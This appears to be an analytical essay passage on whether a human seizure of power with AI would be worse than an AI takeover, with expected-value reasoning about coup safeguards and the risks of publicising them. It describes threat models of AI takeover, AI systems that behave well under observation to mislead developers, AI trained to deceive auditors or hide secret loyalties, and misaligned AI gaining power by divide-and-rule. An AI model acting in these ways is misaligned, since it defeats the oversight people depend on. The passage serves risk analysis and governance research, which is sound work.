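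Davidson didn't think values alone would determine who seizes power. Someone with admirable goals might take over to achieve them, while respect for the law might stop someone whose goals are poor. He thought an AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative and willing to accept correction, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good goals. He also doubted that AI would want something entirely alien, because humans and AI systems tend to learn many of the same concepts.

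Davidson expected humans who seize power to be unusually self-obsessed, and thought people were more likely than AI to hurt others out of sadism or revenge. AI might weaken the selection for such people by letting someone take over with less ruthless politics than earlier dictators needed. A ruler with complete security and enormous wealth would also have less reason to mistreat anyone. Davidson gave a lot of weight to competence, since an AI able to take over the world would probably avoid disastrous mistakes that a human might make, for example in responding to threats. But he conceded that a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

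The weakest part of the argument is the step from present models to future ones. Davidson acknowledged that developers might train later systems mostly on automated tasks, such as programming, where the reward is for finishing the job. Such systems might care more about efficiency than kindness, and might use much of the future for things people don't value. He suggested that developers put an AI programmer in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes assess how it treated them. That might help, but developers would still be judging only the behaviour they could see. After a takeover, they would have good reason to think the AI's earlier good behaviour had misled them.

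A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that people at the Center on Long-Term Risk had often compared the two, and that several people who had considered the question concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Human rulers are more likely to value happiness, friendship and other things that most people enjoy.

A human takeover could still waste a great deal. 80,000 Hours points out that a benevolent ruler might leave most people without political power and impose a narrow set of values. If the Romans or Victorians had made their moral views permanent, nobody could have corrected their mistakes. These arguments compare concentrated power with shared power, so they can't show that human takeover is worse than AI takeover, but they are a reason to doubt that the loss from a human takeover would be trivial.

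### When preventing a coup could do harm

Davidson and colleagues claimed that work on coups would be worthwhile even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people were doing it. An unnamed commenter rejected this reasoning, arguing that a human takeover might end the race to build AI and so prevent an AI takeover. If a human takeover were only a tenth as bad, the commenter said, it might be the best thing that could happen to humanity, and preventing it could do harm.

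Another comment quantified the objection. If human takeover would lose 10% of the future's value and AI takeover nearly all of it, a small increase in the chance of human takeover looks good to anyone who thinks AI takeover is more than 10% likely. This assumes that the increase would reduce the chances of AI takeover and of no takeover by the same proportion.

To see how much depends on that assumption, suppose the chance of AI takeover is 20%, the chance of human takeover is 10%, and the chance of neither is 70%. A safeguard cuts the chance of human takeover by one percentage point, so the chances of the other two outcomes rise by one point in total. If they rise in proportion to their original sizes, the chance of AI takeover rises by 20/90 of a point, or about 0.22 points. The safeguard then does good only if human takeover is more than about 22% as bad as AI takeover. If the chance of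 AI takeover rises by only 0.05 points, the threshold falls to 5%.

The general rule is that preventing human takeover helps when

*h* > *s*

where *h* is the harm from human takeover as a fraction of the harm from AI takeover, and *s* is the net rise in AI takeover risk for each point cut from human takeover. A future without a takeover counts as no harm. If human takeover is at least as bad as AI takeover, as Davidson leaned towards thinking, *h* is at least 1 and the objection fails unless the safeguard has some other cost.

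| Change in AI takeover risk for each point cut from human takeover | When the cut helps | Net effect if human takeover is a tenth as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.22 points | If human takeover is more than 22% as bad | As harmful as 0.12 more points of AI takeover |
| Rises by 0.05 points | If human takeover is more than 5% as bad | As good as 0.05 fewer points of AI takeover |
| Falls by 0.25 points | If human takeover does any harm at all | As good as 0.35 fewer points of AI takeover |

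The last row represents a safeguard that also directly reduces the risk of AI takeover. An audit programme might shift 0.05 points of risk from human takeover to AI takeover, but also remove 0.3 points of AI takeover risk by finding misaligned models. The objection would then fail, however mild human rule might be.

The value of *s* depends on how much more likely an AI takeover is when a safeguard stops a coup than it would have been if the coup had succeeded. Finnveden thought the difference was probably small, because he took a successful coup as a sign that alignment was going well and AI was unlikely to take over anyway. On this view, a successful coup mostly replaces a future in which nobody takes over, which makes *s* closer to 0.05 than to 0.22.

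The commenter who disputed Finnveden's reading of a successful coup also doubted that a coup would end the danger from AI, because countries would still be racing each other. Finnveden replied that a country far enough ahead for a coup might soon be strong enough to end the international race too, but he accepted that this would not work if the race was very close.

Their disagreement supports the objection less than it seems to. If AI would take over in 60% of these cases whether or not the coup succeeded, preventing the coup would add nothing to the risk of AI takeover. The objection holds only if AI takeover is likely without the coup and much less likely after it. That could happen if racing were the main cause of misalignment and a new ruler used his power to slow down. It is less plausible if he took power by rushing poorly tested AI into the army.

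Davidson thought coup attempts would make AI takeover much more likely. A plotter might train AI to deceive auditors, deploy it without proper safeguards, or carry out an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them. A misaligned AI could also gain influence by helping ambitious people gain more power. Davidson believed the conquistadors had used a similar divide-and-rule strategy. Safeguards that discourage coup attempts would prevent some AI takeovers as well as some human ones, which could make *s* negative.

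Finnveden still accepted part of the objection. Anyone who thinks human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover has to be careful about side effects, because they will vary a lot between safeguards. More alignment audits would clearly still be worthwhile, but opposing a central project might not be if competition between the separate projects made their AI much less safe.

The example also shows how heavily the original claim depends on neglectedness. If human takeover is half as likely as AI takeover and a tenth as bad, it accounts for a twentieth as much expected harm. To prevent more harm for the same effort, work on human takeover would have to remove a share of its risk more than 20 times as large as the share that work on AI takeover removes, leaving aside any effect each has on the other risk. The first few good researchers in a new field might achieve that, but it would become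 less likely as more people joined.

### Whether warnings could start a scramble for power

Publicising the risk could also increase it. 80,000 Hours says that people who hope to gain power might organise against safeguards, or use a detailed description to learn how to seize it. Others might come to think that everyone else was trying to seize power, and try to do so first.

One LessWrong commenter imagined that leaders might respond to the coup report by appointing allies to supervise AI companies, so that any takeover would be by their own side, and by speeding up the race with China. The commenter didn't endorse this outlook and offered it only as something to consider.

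Another commenter replied that such a strategy would be foolish for almost everyone who tried it. Only one person or a small, close group can win, and allies may turn on each other, so most people would be better off cooperating to make a coup impossible. The original commenter agreed, but pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union kept supporting dictators whose loyalty was doubtful during the Cold War. Leaders may therefore choose a bad strategy even when a better one is available.

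80,000 Hours recommends that people working on the problem use less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". It also recommends work that a plotter would find hard to misuse. An audit method or a disclosure rule is safer to publish than a detailed plan for taking over a country. People who lack good judgement about these dangers, and have no one to supply it, should probably work on something else. For now, 80,000 Hours thinks most people should keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly.

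How much a warning would teach a plotter depends on how the plotter would seize power. A president can see the value of an army that always obeys without reading about it, but legislators and officers may need to hear about the danger before they approve contracts for military AI. A company executive might learn more from a detailed account of how to hide an AI system's loyalty from auditors. Researchers could reasonably publish the case for independent checks on military AI, but give only the people building defences against secret loyalties the details that would most help a plotter.
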